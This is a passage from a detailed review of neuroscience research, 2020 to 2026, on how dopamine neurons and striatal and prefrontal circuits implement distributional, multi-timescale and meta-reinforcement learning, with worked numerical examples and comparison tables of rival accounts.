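Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024), in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, started from a principle long used to explain vision and hearing, that sensory neurons convey as much information as they can with a limited number of cells and spikes. They worked out which set of S-shaped response curves would convey the most information about a given distribution of rewards within those limits.

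In the best set, the neurons' midpoints (the rewards at which they reach half their maximum response) are concentrated where rewards are common. The curves are also steepest there. The third feature is the gain, or maximum response:

gain is proportional to 1 / (1 − P)^α

P is the fraction of rewards that fall below the neuron's midpoint, and α is a number between 0 and 1. When Schütt and colleagues fitted the theory to the mouse recordings, they estimated α at 0.67. With that value, a neuron whose midpoint is at the 90th percentile of rewards would have about three times the gain of one at the median. A neuron that responds only to large rewards rarely fires much, so its bursts can be bigger without raising the average number of spikes.

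They tested this on 39 of the 40 neurons that Dabney's group had analysed. Neurons with higher reversal points had higher gains (r = 0.64) and shallower slopes (r = −0.55). The researchers knew of no earlier report of either trend, and distributional learning doesn't explain them unless it is modified. The efficient code also explains the link between asymmetry and reversal point, which Dabney's group had treated as a sign of distributional learning. A neuron with a high gain reaches its resting rate near the bottom of its S-curve, where the curve bends upwards, so its response is steeper above that point than below it.

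These trends are better evidence than the close numerical fit, because the researchers had fitted four quantities in the model, including α, to the same neurons. The real response curves were also shallower than the theory predicted. But the theory also applies to the monkey recordings. For the two juice distributions, 39 of 40 simulated neurons had steeper responses when 0.4 was the most common amount, as did 31 of the 40 real neurons in the researchers' analysis.

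A neuron can learn an efficient code with three simple updates. Its midpoint moves up or down by unequal steps after each reward, almost exactly as in distributional learning. Its slope increases when a reward falls in the range where its response changes quickly, and decreases otherwise. Its gain falls after large rewards and rises after small ones. Schütt and colleagues therefore extend the distributional rule by adding updates for slope and gain. They compare their theory with Louie's and with the Laplace code, in which neurons with different settings jointly represent the size and timing of future rewards. Neither was meant to explain the trends in gain and slope. Schütt and colleagues' theory does not yet cover delayed rewards or tasks in which the animal has to act.

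### Errors about different features

Dopamine neurons differ even more while an animal is still working for its reward. In one experiment, 20 mice could earn water by running through a virtual T-shaped maze and turning towards the side where more towers had appeared. Recordings from 303 dopamine neurons showed that some responded to the mouse's position, some to its viewing angle and some to towers on one side. When the water came, most of the neurons responded similarly.

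The feature-specific model, which the same laboratories published in 2024, explains this by the wiring. The value of a situation is a weighted sum over its features, such as the distance travelled and the number of towers seen. In the standard theory, every dopamine neuron receives the whole sum, but here each receives mainly the part that comes from its own feature:

dᵢ = r/N + wᵢ·(γ·fᵢ(next) − fᵢ(now))

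The feature is f, its weight is w, and N is the number of neurons. The neurons' errors add up to the ordinary prediction error, so if dopamine mixes thoroughly in the striatum, learning proceeds as in the standard theory.

The modellers trained a deep reinforcement learning agent on video of the same maze and calculated an error for each of its 64 memory units. These units varied in much the same way as the neurons. The model predicted that a neuron which responds to towers on the left should respond more when the left side already has more towers, because another left tower then makes a correct choice more likely. The researchers checked their earlier recordings and found this pattern. A simple sensory response to towers wouldn't depend on the count.

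*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) reports that dopamine neurons projecting to the dorsomedial striatum have visual responses that also fit the model. But the paper notes that these responses could come from the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that receives input from the eyes, in which case the model's wiring wouldn't be the cause.

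The feature-specific equation can also produce different reversal points like those in the 2020 mouse experiment. Suppose that two neurons contribute 0.7 and 0.3 to a total prediction of 1, and a reward of exactly 1 arrives. Each neuron receives half of the reward, so their errors are 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 and 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. The first pauses and the second bursts, although the reward was fully predicted. Varied reversal points alone can't distinguish this model from distributional learning. But the feature-specific model gives each neuron's response the same slope above and below its reversal point, so it doesn't explain the link between asymmetry and reversal point.

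### Causes learned backwards from reward

All of these accounts keep the idea that dopamine neurons compare rewards with predictions. Jeong and colleagues (2022) rejected that idea and proposed that, after a reward, an animal looks back to see what preceded it, and that dopamine signals whether an event is likely to be a cause worth learning about. They called their model ANCCR, for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations".

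Looking back from a reward can give a very different result from looking forward from a cue. If a light comes on 100 times, water follows 10 times, and water never comes at any other time, then the light is followed by water only 10% of the time, but it comes before every drop. Temporal-difference learning depends on how often water follows the light, and Jeong's model depends on how often the light comes before water. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, by Garr, Janak and colleagues, supported the model in rats. The experiment paired two cues with two different foods and then also gave one of the foods without a cue. A causal model captured the changes in the dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement learning model did.

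The most detailed reply came from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory, which had also recorded the mouse neurons of the 2020 study. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, trained 30 mice on an odour, A, that was followed by water 75% of the time. One group then received extra water in trials that had previously been blank. Another group received the same extra water, but after a new odour, C. In both groups, the share of rewards that followed odour A fell from all to half, so a model that depends on this share should predict the same change in both.

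Mice that received unannounced extra water licked less in response to odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell. Mice whose extra water was signalled by odour C licked as much as before. Their dopamine response showed a small but statistically significant fall, although the paper's abstract describes it as unchanged. The first group had eight mice and the second had five.

Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference, but only if the animal also learns a value for the time between trials. The response to odour A is then roughly the value of waiting for its water minus the value of the interval just before the odour. If these are 0.7 and 0, the response is 0.7. Unannounced water during the interval might raise its value to 0.3, which would reduce the response to 0.4. If odour C announces that water, much of the extra value goes to odour C, so the response to odour A falls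 less.

This defence works only with some ways of representing the task. The simplest version of the theory gives the interval no value, so it predicts no change in either group. Another version, in which the mouse times the whole trial perfectly, predicts a fall in both. If researchers can choose the representation after seeing the data, the theory is hard to refute. Qian and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that recurrent networks trained with temporal-difference learning develop representations similar to the best one the researchers had designed by hand.

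### Learning rates, actions and flavours

Coddington and colleagues (2023) argued that dopamine adjusts how fast mice learn from their actions, so it would correspond to the learning rate a rather than the error d. Under both accounts, more dopamine at a reward usually means faster learning, so many experiments can't distinguish them. Pauses in dopamine are more informative because a pause would lower a prediction if dopamine is the error signal, but would only slow learning if it is the learning rate.

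The blocking experiment of Steinberg and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this idea. Their rats already predicted the reward, so raising a would have left a·d close to 0, but the rats still learned. This result is not decisive, because the light used to activate their dopamine neurons may have driven the cells more strongly than a natural reward does. The title of an April 2024 preprint also contradicts the idea: *Mesolimbic dopamine encodes reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*.

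Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) proposed that some dopamine signals concern actions and not value. Such a signal would be large when an animal makes a movement it rarely makes in that situation, and would shrink as the movement becomes routine. It could strengthen habits without any reward. Both this signal and prediction errors could exist in different neurons, so the proposal challenges the idea that all dopamine neurons have the same function more than it challenges the prediction-error theory. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) had contrasted the highly varied dopamine activity around movement with a much more uniform response to prediction errors. The researchers who proposed the feature-specific model also acknowledge that dopamine signals in the dorsomedial striatum seem to follow the direction of movement, which their model doesn't predict.

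*The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) reviews studies of rats and people and concludes that dopamine signals carry much more information than a single value. In one of the experiments behind this view, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded dopamine neurons in rats while changing either the number of drops or the flavour of an expected reward. The neurons fired more for extra drops and for a new flavour. Under the standard theory, a preference for one flavour would not explain this result, because a change to the less preferred flavour should reduce firing, and the paper reports increases.

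### What would separate the accounts

For each rival explanation, the table lists an observation that could distinguish it from distributional learning. For rare rewards, gain and flavour, existing data favour the rival, though distributional learning could still be part of the explanation. For announced rewards, Qian's data favour prediction errors. Experiments since 2024 have tested distributional learning more directly.

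| Rival account | Observation | Distributional learning predicts | The rival predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger responses to rare rewards | Response to errors of equal size, corrected for reversal point | The same whether the reward is rare or common | Larger when the reward is rare |
| Normalized rewards | A neuron's asymmetry after all rewards become larger | No change | A shift towards negative errors, unless σ adapts |
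| Efficient code | Gain of neurons with low and high reversal points | No particular relation | Higher gain at high reversal points |
| Feature-specific errors | Reversal points when the reward is always the same size | All settle at that size | They remain different |
| Causes learned backwards | Response to a cue after extra rewards, announced or not | A smaller fall if another cue announces them | The same fall in both cases |
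| Learning rate | Effect of a dopamine pause on what the animal has learned | The prediction falls | Learning only slows |
| Value-free action signal | Response to an unusual movement that doesn't change the expected reward | None | A burst |
| Associations beyond value | Response to a new flavour of equal value | None | A burst |

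## 2024 to 2026: new tests of distributional coding

The 2020 mouse analysis mostly concerned the error signals of dopamine neurons, which in theory train a range of predictions in the striatum. Researchers had found signals for the spread of rewards in several other brain regions, but not in the striatum. Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, which had supplied the 2020 recordings, looked for them there. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that *Nature* published in 2025, reports that the striatum carries such signals too.

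### Fixed and variable rewards

Thirsty mice learned what six odours signalled. Two signalled no water, two signalled 4 microlitres every time, and two signalled either 2 or 6 microlitres at even odds, so the last four odours all predicted 4 microlitres on average. The mice licked about equally in anticipation of fixed and variable water, and their movements and pupils did not reliably differ. Any difference in how neurons responded to the fixed and variable odours was therefore unlikely to come from a preference or from movement.

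In the preprint, researchers recorded 13,997 striatal neurons in 12 mice with Neuropixels, thin probes with hundreds of recording sites. In the second before the water came, the largest pattern of variation in the neurons' activity separated rewarded from unrewarded odours and explained about 73% of the differences between trial types. The second largest explained 10% and separated odours that predicted a fixed amount of water from those that predicted a variable amount. A classifier trained to tell one fixed-reward odour from one variable-reward odour also did better than chance on the other pair, so the signal reflected the spread of the rewards and not only the particular odours.

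This signal was in the activity of the population as a whole. The researchers found fewer single neurons that tracked the variance than they would have expected from the cells' preferences for particular odours.

Lowet and colleagues explain the signal by differences between the two main types of striatal cell. Because D1 cells learn mostly from bursts of dopamine and D2 cells mostly from pauses, D1 cells should become more optimistic and D2 cells more pessimistic. In their model, a D1 cell's activity increases as its prediction rises, while a D2 cell's activity decreases.

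Suppose s, the share of weight on positive errors, is 0.8 for a D1 cell and 0.2 for a D2 cell, and the D2 cell's activity is 8 minus its prediction. For the variable odours, each cell's prediction settles at 2 + 4s.

| Water | D1 prediction | D1 activity | D2 prediction | D2 activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Always 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 or 6 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

In the model, both cells are more active for variable than for fixed water, and average firing in the recordings was slightly higher for the variable odours. The model also predicts that, in D1 cells, the response to no water differs more from the response to variable water than from the response to fixed water (5.2 against 4). In D2 cells, it predicts the reverse (2.8 against 4). Imaging of 945 D1 cells and 1,106 D2 cells, from four mice per cell type, showed this pattern.

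They then used light to excite or silence one of the two cell types at a time while the mouse waited for water. Their model predicted the changes in licking for each odour better than other distributional codes, apart from a nearly identical quantile version. The model calculates licking from the average of the predictions, so this experiment shows that both cell types affect what the mouse expects, but not that the mouse uses their spread.

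### What happens without dopamine

Before training some of the mice, the researchers injected a toxin into one side of the lower striatum to kill the dopamine neurons that project there. In five mice, they later compared the two hemispheres. Neurons on the damaged side distinguished rewarded from unrewarded odours as well as those on the intact side did, but they were worse at distinguishing fixed from variable water rewards. It was also harder to tell from their activity which odour the mouse had smelled, mainly because their responses to fixed and variable odours were more alike. Similarly, the *Ms. Pac-Man* agent that learned distributions had kept more detail about the screen than the one that didn't.

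The survival of average value is hard to reconcile with any theory in which dopamine teaches value, including the distributional one. Lowet and colleagues suggest that some dopamine neurons may have survived the toxin, that information about value may have come from the intact hemisphere, or that learning an average may not require dopamine.

These results also don't require dopamine neurons to differ from one another. Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, simulated an algorithm in which D1 and D2 values sum to one prediction and learn from the same error. With their settings, an error of +0.5 raises the D1 value by 0.075 and the D2 value by 0.025, and an error of −0.5 lowers the D1 value by 0.025 and the D2 value by 0.075. After one of each error, the sum is unchanged, but the gap between the two values has grown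 by 0.1. If the values also decay slowly, the gap settles at a size that reflects how much the reward varies. The striatum could therefore represent this variability even if every dopamine neuron sent the same signal.

Normalized rewards could also produce a variance signal. With Louie's curve, a cell with σ = 5 would settle at 0.39 for fixed water and 0.36 for variable water, while a cell with σ = 40 would settle slightly higher for variable water than for fixed water. The finding that D1 and D2 cells differ in the predicted way is therefore better evidence for Lowet's model than the variance signal alone.

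### Learning from good and bad surprises in monkeys

The mice in the 2020 study had already learned their task, so Dabney's group could measure only how steeply each cell's firing changed with good and bad surprises, not how much the cell learned from them. In *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024) reanalysed older recordings from two pairs of macaques to look for differences in how much cells learn from good and bad surprises.

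The first pair chose between pictures that indicated different chances of a fixed reward. In the anterior cingulate cortex, 41 of 213 neurons signalled prediction errors, and the researchers repeated the main tests of 2020 on these neurons. Their reversal points correlated between two halves of the trials (R = 0.44) and between two sets of pictures (R = 0.41). Neurons that gave more weight to positive errors tended to have higher reversal points (R = 0.41).

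The measure isn't quite the same as in dopamine neurons, however. Many cortical cells fire above their resting rate for every picture, so Muller and colleagues defined each cell's reversal point relative to its average response. This reversal point mostly describes how the cell's response curve bends, and the researchers acknowledge that normalized rewards could produce the bend.

The second pair of monkeys had to keep learning, because the rewards linked to four pictures changed every five to nine trials. Suppose two neurons both start with a prediction of 0 and a reward of 1 arrives. If the first neuron's learning rate for good surprises is 0.4, its prediction rises to 0.4, and another reward of 1 produces an error of 0.6. If the other neuron's rate is 0.1, the second error is 0.9. How much a neuron's response shrinks after a surprise therefore indicates how much it learned.

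In data from 94 cingulate neurons, a model with separate learning rates and separate firing slopes for good and bad surprises predicted held-out responses better than three simpler models did. The balance between the two learning rates was consistent across halves of the data (R = 0.62). It correlated only moderately with the balance between the slopes (R = 0.37), so slopes are an imperfect substitute for learning rates.

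Muller and colleagues found little evidence of distributional learning in the other regions they tested. In the first data set, only 7 of 140 orbitofrontal neurons and 26 of 257 lateral prefrontal neurons signalled prediction errors, too few for a firm conclusion. They also can't say whether the cingulate cortex inherits its diversity from dopamine neurons or develops it separately, perhaps through meta-reinforcement learning.

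### How several discount rates reveal when a reward will come

The 2020 study concerned the size and probability of rewards. But the value of a cue also depends on how long the reward will take, and a value computed with a single discount factor doesn't distinguish size from delay. With γ = 0.9 per second, a value of 0.81 could mean a reward of 1 in two seconds or about 1.11 in three.

A second learner with γ = 0.5 resolves the ambiguity, because its value is 0.25 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. The ratio of the two learners' values is (0.9/0.5)ᵗ, or 1.8ᵗ, whatever the size of the reward. A ratio of 3.24 means a delay of two seconds, and a ratio of 5.83 means three. In the first case, dividing 0.81 by 0.9² then gives the reward's size, 1.

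The same method works for several rewards, provided there are enough discount factors. If r₁ arrives after one second and r₂ after two, the two values are:

V(γ = 0.9) = 0.9·r₁ + 0.81·r₂

V(γ = 0.5) = 0.5·r₁ + 0.25·r₂

Values of 2.52 and 1.00 fit only r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 2. Recovering r₁ and r₂ from these values is the discrete version of inverting a Laplace transform, and it is sensitive to noise. If the second value is 1.05 instead of 1.00, the solution changes to about r₁ = 1.23 and r₂ = 1.75. Practical decoders therefore include a penalty that discourages extreme solutions.

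Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, first tested the idea in simulated agents. Agents with discount factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 reported the time of a reward more accurately than agents with only one discount factor. They could do so even before they had finished learning, because incomplete learning shrinks all the values by about the same proportion and leaves their ratios nearly unchanged.

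To test whether dopamine neurons also differ in this way, Masset and colleagues trained eight mice with four odours, which signalled water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They identified 78 dopamine neurons and analysed the 50 that met their criteria. Exponential discounting, which the temporal-difference rule produces, fitted single neurons better than hyperbolic discounting, in which value drops quickly at first and then more slowly.

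The neurons' discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A neuron one standard deviation above the average would respond to water due in 3.75 seconds at about 38% of its response to immediate water. For a neuron one standard deviation below, the figure would be about 2%.

A decoder using the neurons' responses to the odours recovered the three longer delays better than a model with a single discount factor did, but it did no better on the 0.6-second delay. The researchers tested the decoder on separate trials, but they estimated the discount factors from responses to the same four odours, so part of this success is built in. A stricter test used a second task, in which a virtual corridor moved past the mouse for 7.35 seconds before water arrived.

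In the corridor, 53 of 90 neurons, from 13 mice, fired more as the mice approached the reward, and 32 fired less. Different discount factors can explain both patterns. If value grows by 25% a second, a neuron with γ = 0.8 has no error, because 0.8 × 1.25 − 1 = 0. With γ = 0.9 the error is +0.125 times the current value, and with γ = 0.7 it is −0.125 times the current value. Both errors get larger as value grows, so the neuron with γ = 0.9 ramps up and the one with γ = 0.7 ramps down.

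The researchers recorded 43 of the neurons in both tasks on the same day. The two estimates of each neuron's discount factor correlated at 0.45, and the decoder could use the corridor estimates to recover the longer odour delays better than chance. This suggests that neurons that discount more steeply in one task tend to do so in the other. But the main corridor analysis assumed that all the neurons share one value function, whereas in distributional learning each channel has its own. Separate value functions fitted similarly well, so the recordings don't show which is right.

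### Size and delay together

Another laboratory, at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon, also published a study in *Nature* in June 2025. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine neurons differ in how they respond to both the size and the delay of rewards. They argue that the neurons jointly represent how much reward may come and when.

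A joint map contains information that separate predictions of size and delay leave out. Suppose one cue is equally likely to lead to 1 microlitre after one second or 5 microlitres after six seconds, and another is equally likely to lead to 5 microlitres after one second or 1 microlitre after six seconds. Both cues have the same possible sizes and delays, but with γ = 0.9 their values are about 1.8 and 2.5. In a doctoral thesis, Sousa (2024) calls the algorithm time-magnitude reinforcement learning and describes an efficient code that adapts to the rewards in the environment, much like the one Schütt's group derived.

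This is the most independent check on the diversity of dopamine neurons, though its sample is also small. The paper's supplement lists 43 identified neurons from six mice, 29 of them from two animals.

The two laboratories' data imply that the neurons discount future rewards at different rates. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) puts the discount factor at about 0.9 per second in Sousa's data and 0.56 in Masset's. A reward four seconds away would keep 66% of its value at the first rate and 10% at the second. The difference between the tasks might explain this if the code adapts to the delays that an animal encounters. A neuron's discount factor would then not be fixed, though it could keep its rank among those of neighbouring neurons.

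### Where the neurons send their signals

Dopamine neurons also differ by where they project, so a sample that mixes several populations may look more varied than any one of them. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) recorded and labelled single dopamine neurons while mice learned to associate a sound with a reward. They used each neuron's proteins and location to infer which part of the striatum it projects to, as described in their 2022 preprint, *Distributional coding of associative learning within projection-defined populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*. Different populations carried different mixtures of information about sounds, movements and rewards.

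In this paper's title, "distributional" means that information is spread across populations of neurons, not that the neurons learn the distribution of possible rewards. The paper therefore doesn't test the 2020 theory. Its result still matters for the theory because it shows that optimism and pessimism don't account for all the variety among dopamine neurons.

A 2025 conference abstract, *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum*, addresses both kinds of variety. Matias and five co-authors measured dopamine activity throughout the striatum. They found reward prediction errors everywhere, but responses to unpleasant events varied by region. For example, a puff of air activated dopamine fibres in the dorsomedial striatum but caused only a brief two-part response in the dorsolateral striatum.

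They then recorded single dopamine neurons whose targets they had identified. The neurons that signalled only prediction errors projected to the lateral shell of the nucleus accumbens and broadly across the striatum. Lowet's group had found the strongest signal for spread in the lateral shell, which is part of the lower striatum. Differences among the prediction-error neurons fitted distributional learning, with a code closer to quantiles than to the expectiles that Dabney's group had preferred. If this holds up, even neurons that signal only prediction errors differ from one another. The abstract doesn't give the number of animals or cells, so the strength of the evidence is hard to judge.

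### Cells that provide the prediction

In all these accounts, dopamine neurons subtract a prediction that must come from somewhere. The 2020 study pointed to inhibitory cells near the dopamine neurons as the source, but in an October 2025 preprint, Campbell and colleagues traced the signal to D1 cells in the striatum.

To study learning in the nucleus accumbens without the many other effects of a natural reward, the researchers followed an odour with light that activated dopamine fibres there, instead of giving the mice water. Over several days, five mice developed a dopamine response to the odour and a dip when the light failed to come, though each was only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. D1 cells also came to respond more strongly to the odour, but D2 cells did not.

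The researchers then stimulated D1 cells directly in mice that had learned nothing about the odours. If the D1 signal represents value and jumps from 0 to 1 for a few seconds, the temporal-difference equation with γ = 0.53 and one-second steps gives three results:

- **at the start,** 0.53 × 1 − 0 = 0.53, a burst;
- **while the signal stays at 1,** 0.53 × 1 − 1 = −0.47, firing below the resting rate;
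- **at the end,** 0 − 1 = −1, a deeper dip.

Dopamine neurons followed this pattern. Their reduced firing during steady stimulation is the most informative part, because a circuit that signalled only changes in value would return to its resting rate. From the size and timing of the burst and dip, Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second, close to Masset's 0.56. They suggest that each neuron's discount factor could depend on the balance between its excitatory and inhibitory inputs.

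Campbell and colleagues also tested the circuit with real rewards by silencing the nucleus accumbens in trained mice. Dopamine neurons then responded much more to predicted water, but not to unpredicted water, and they responded less to the odour that signalled the water. This is what should happen if the region provides the prediction. But D1 cells are inhibitory, so it is unclear how they trigger a burst in dopamine neurons. Campbell and colleagues think D1 cells probably silence other inhibitory cells that normally inhibit dopamine neurons.

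The circuit's time horizon may also vary across the striatum, but the evidence conflicts on the direction. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals discount future rewards faster in the dorsolateral striatum than in the lower striatum. Campbell and colleagues estimated the opposite pattern in mice, but the differences between regions weren't statistically significant.

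In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (June 2026), Mesa reported other scientists' reactions to the study while it was still a preprint. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the causal model that rivals temporal-difference learning, said the results don't completely rule out his model. Kauê Costa wanted evidence that stimulating the circuit changes an animal's choices. Nathaniel Daw called the study beautiful but noted that how the brain determines a reward's value remains unclear. The experiment could not address this because the researchers used light to supply the reward signal themselves.

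### How far the 2020 claim has been tested

Campbell's preprint supports the temporal-difference rule but does not test distributional coding. The table covers the studies relevant to specific parts of the 2020 claim.

| Part of the 2020 claim | Newer evidence | Result | Source of the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine neurons differ in the reward sizes they predict | Sousa and colleagues; Matias | Supported, with differences in delay added by Sousa's group | Lisbon; Matias's abstract |
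| The striatum represents the spread of rewards | Lowet and colleagues | Supported, with separate roles for D1 and D2 cells | Uchida's laboratory |
| Cells learn at different rates from good and bad surprises | Muller and colleagues | Supported in monkey cortex, not tested in dopamine neurons | Older recordings from Berkeley and London |
| Neurons keep their rank from one task to another | Masset and colleagues | Supported for discount factors, not tested for optimism | Uchida's laboratory |

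Much of this evidence comes from the group that supplied the original data. Uchida co-wrote the papers by Lowet, Masset and Campbell, and Matias co-wrote two of them. Although Muller's paper used data from other laboratories, one of its authors, Zeb Kurth-Nelson, had also worked on the 2020 study. Sousa's recordings are independent, but in Neuroscience News Sousa traces the idea for the project to a talk by Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, who helped bring distributional learning into neuroscience.

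None of these experiments activated only optimistic dopamine neurons to see whether the animal would learn a distorted distribution. Lowet and colleagues suggest that optimistic neurons may form circuits with D1 cells, and pessimistic neurons may form separate circuits with D2 cells. If so, experimenters might be able to use that wiring to target one group at a time.

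## 2023 to 2026: tests of the prefrontal account in animals and people

Distributional learning concerns what dopamine neurons signal. According to the 2018 meta-reinforcement learning theory, that signal trains a network in the prefrontal cortex, which can then learn quickly through its activity alone.

The closest experiments since then bear on this central claim and on the prediction that a trained network's activity should help predict the activity of neurons. None of them included the other two tests that follow from Wang and colleagues' predictions, which are disrupting dopamine while animals are first learning a task and silencing the prefrontal cortex while recording dopamine.

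### Blocking plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex

If the theory is right, an animal needs plasticity (changes in the strength of connections between neurons) to become good at learning a task, but should then be able to learn from trial to trial without it. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested this in mice that licked a left or right spout for water. One spout received water more often, with probabilities of 0.6 against 0.1 or 0.525 against 0.175, and the probabilities changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, the mice got better at using recent rewards to choose a spout.

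The researchers gave neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex a light-activated inhibitor of CaMKII, an enzyme that connections between neurons need to strengthen. The inhibitor stops new strengthening but does not affect existing connections. They switched it on for three seconds after every choice for 30 sessions. The five treated mice at first performed like the five control mice, but fell behind from about the sixth session and were still behind in the last ten.

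Another five mice first learned the task with the inhibitor off. When the researchers then blocked plasticity in every other session, they detected no change in how the mice used recent rewards. Blocking plasticity therefore impaired the slow learning across sessions but not the fast learning within them.

The fast learning needed activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. When the researchers silenced it before about 13% of choices, the mice largely stopped using past rewards on those trials and fell back on a preference for one side. Their use of past rewards mostly returned on the next trials.

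These results agree well with the theory, but they don't show whether dopamine drives the learning, because blocking CaMKII prevents connections from strengthening whatever the cause. The treated mice also still learned, though slowly. In the expert mice, the fast learning could have relied on short-term changes at the connections, which the inhibitor doesn't block, or on plasticity in another region.

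Hattori and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on the same task, with the weights fixed during each 500-trial session. These networks used plain recurrent units, without the gates in Wang's networks. During training, both the networks and the mouse cortex came to represent value more strongly and more stably. But unlike the mice, the networks learned to alternate between spouts, an effective strategy because water stays at an unvisited spout until the animal collects it. The signal for the difference in value between the two sides also tracked behaviour in the networks but not in the mice.

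### A memory that fades

Learning that happens in neural activity should be easier to lose than learning that changes connections, because a changed connection can last for days but a pattern of activity has to be kept going. Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026) looked for this weakness in mice in *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, a preprint from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory. In the stable version of their task, one odour always signalled water and another never did. In the changing version, the two odours swapped meanings halfway through every session.

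Experienced mice in the changing task learned that an odour had become good with a time constant of 2.4 trials, against 80.5 trials for mice new to the stable task. If learning follows an exponential curve, five trials complete about 88% of the change for the experienced mice and 6% for the new ones. But after a break of one day, or a pause of 300 seconds within a session, the experienced mice no longer told the odours apart on the first trial. Mice in the stable task still told them apart after eight days.

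Lee and colleagues then injected a drug that blocks CaMKII into the basolateral amygdala, a region beneath the cortex that helps attach value to cues. The drug impaired learning on the first day of the stable task but had no effect on experts in the changing task. Silencing the region with light impaired both groups, so the experts still relied on its activity.

The drug spared the experts' fast learning, as in Hattori's mice, and the fading is independent evidence that the experts held the current values in neural activity. The location is a problem for the 2018 theory because the amygdala is not part of the prefrontal network it describes. Many recurrent circuits may be able to learn to learn.

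Evidence from the prefrontal cortex is so far mostly correlational. In the preprint *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) tracked hundreds of prefrontal neurons over many days in four rats. The rats collected rewards at six ports in three patches. Each patch yielded less reward while a rat stayed there and recovered once the rat left.

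As the rats learned the rule, the average strength with which single neurons signalled value hardly changed, but the pattern of activity across the population did. Early on, a reward and a missed reward pushed the activity in opposite directions. Later, both pushed it towards leaving the patch, as would be expected if the rat knew that the patch was running out. Sun and colleagues did not manipulate dopamine or plasticity in the experiments they describe, so they found a change that the theory predicts but did not establish its cause.

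The prediction about matching activity also has some support. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network trained by meta-learning reproduces activity patterns from the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques making simple choices.

### Rewards that change choices without dopamine

Mice that have already learned a task provide a harder test of the theory's account of dopamine. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, used a version of the two-step task. A mouse chose left or right, which led to an upper or lower port. Each choice led to its usual port 80% of the time. One port gave water with a probability of 0.8 and the other with a probability of 0.2, and these probabilities swapped from time to time. In some blocks, both ports gave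 water half the time.

Because the ports swap together, a single hidden fact, which port is currently the good one, determines everything the mouse needs to know. Bayesian inference is the standard way to track such a fact. It starts from a degree of belief in each possibility and revises it according to how well each one predicted what happened. If p is the belief that the upper port is the good one, a reward there changes it to:

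p(new) = 0.8·p / (0.8·p + 0.2·(1 − p))

A reward at the upper port raises p from 0.5 to 0.8, ignoring the blocks with equal odds and the chance of a swap. The expected reward at that port rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and at the lower port it falls to 0.32. A learner that stores a separate value for each port would not change its estimate for the lower port after this reward.

Once the researchers had adjusted both models to fit the mice, choices no longer distinguished the two strategies, but dopamine responses did. After a reward at one port, the dopamine response to arriving at the other port on the next trial was smaller, as inference predicts. The signal still looked like a prediction error, most clearly in the nucleus accumbens, where a higher-value port led to more dopamine on arrival and less when the outcome came.

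The researchers then used light to activate dopamine neurons in seven mice. Activation just after the left or right choice made the mouse more likely to repeat that choice. Activation at the outcome, when natural dopamine responses were largest, did not affect the next choice, although the water had a strong effect. The data were about 21 times more probable if the stimulation had no effect than if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting dopamine neurons at the outcome in another seven mice didn't change later choices either. Control tasks showed that both kinds of light could reinforce or discourage an action immediately before it.

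Blanco-Pozo and colleagues explain this with a two-part network. A recurrent part, representing the prefrontal cortex, learns to predict the next observation from past observations and actions. A simpler part, representing the basal ganglia (the striatum and connected structures), receives the recurrent activity and learns values and actions from prediction errors. The network still tracked the hidden state from trial to trial after they trained it and froze its weights.

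In this network, a reward changes the next choice because it is evidence about which port is good, and recurrent activity carries that evidence forward. Dopamine at the outcome strengthens the poke the mouse has just made at the lit port, so it doesn't affect whether the mouse goes left or right on the next trial. Dopamine just after the left-or-right choice strengthens that choice.

The result supports one half of the 2018 theory, that fast learning in trained animals happens in neural activity. It counts against the version in which dopamine also carries information about recent rewards to the prefrontal network, because false dopamine signals should then have misled the mice. It also suggests another explanation for Stopper's experiment, in which altering dopamine changed rats' preferences between levers. In that experiment, food directly followed the lever press, so dopamine could have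 reinforced the press in the ordinary way.

The larger disagreement is over what trains the cortex. In the 2018 theory, reward trains it through dopamine, while in Blanco-Pozo's model, errors in predicting observations train it. The mice had trained for four to six weeks before these tests, so the experiment can't show which of the two had shaped their cortex.

### Networks with one to four units

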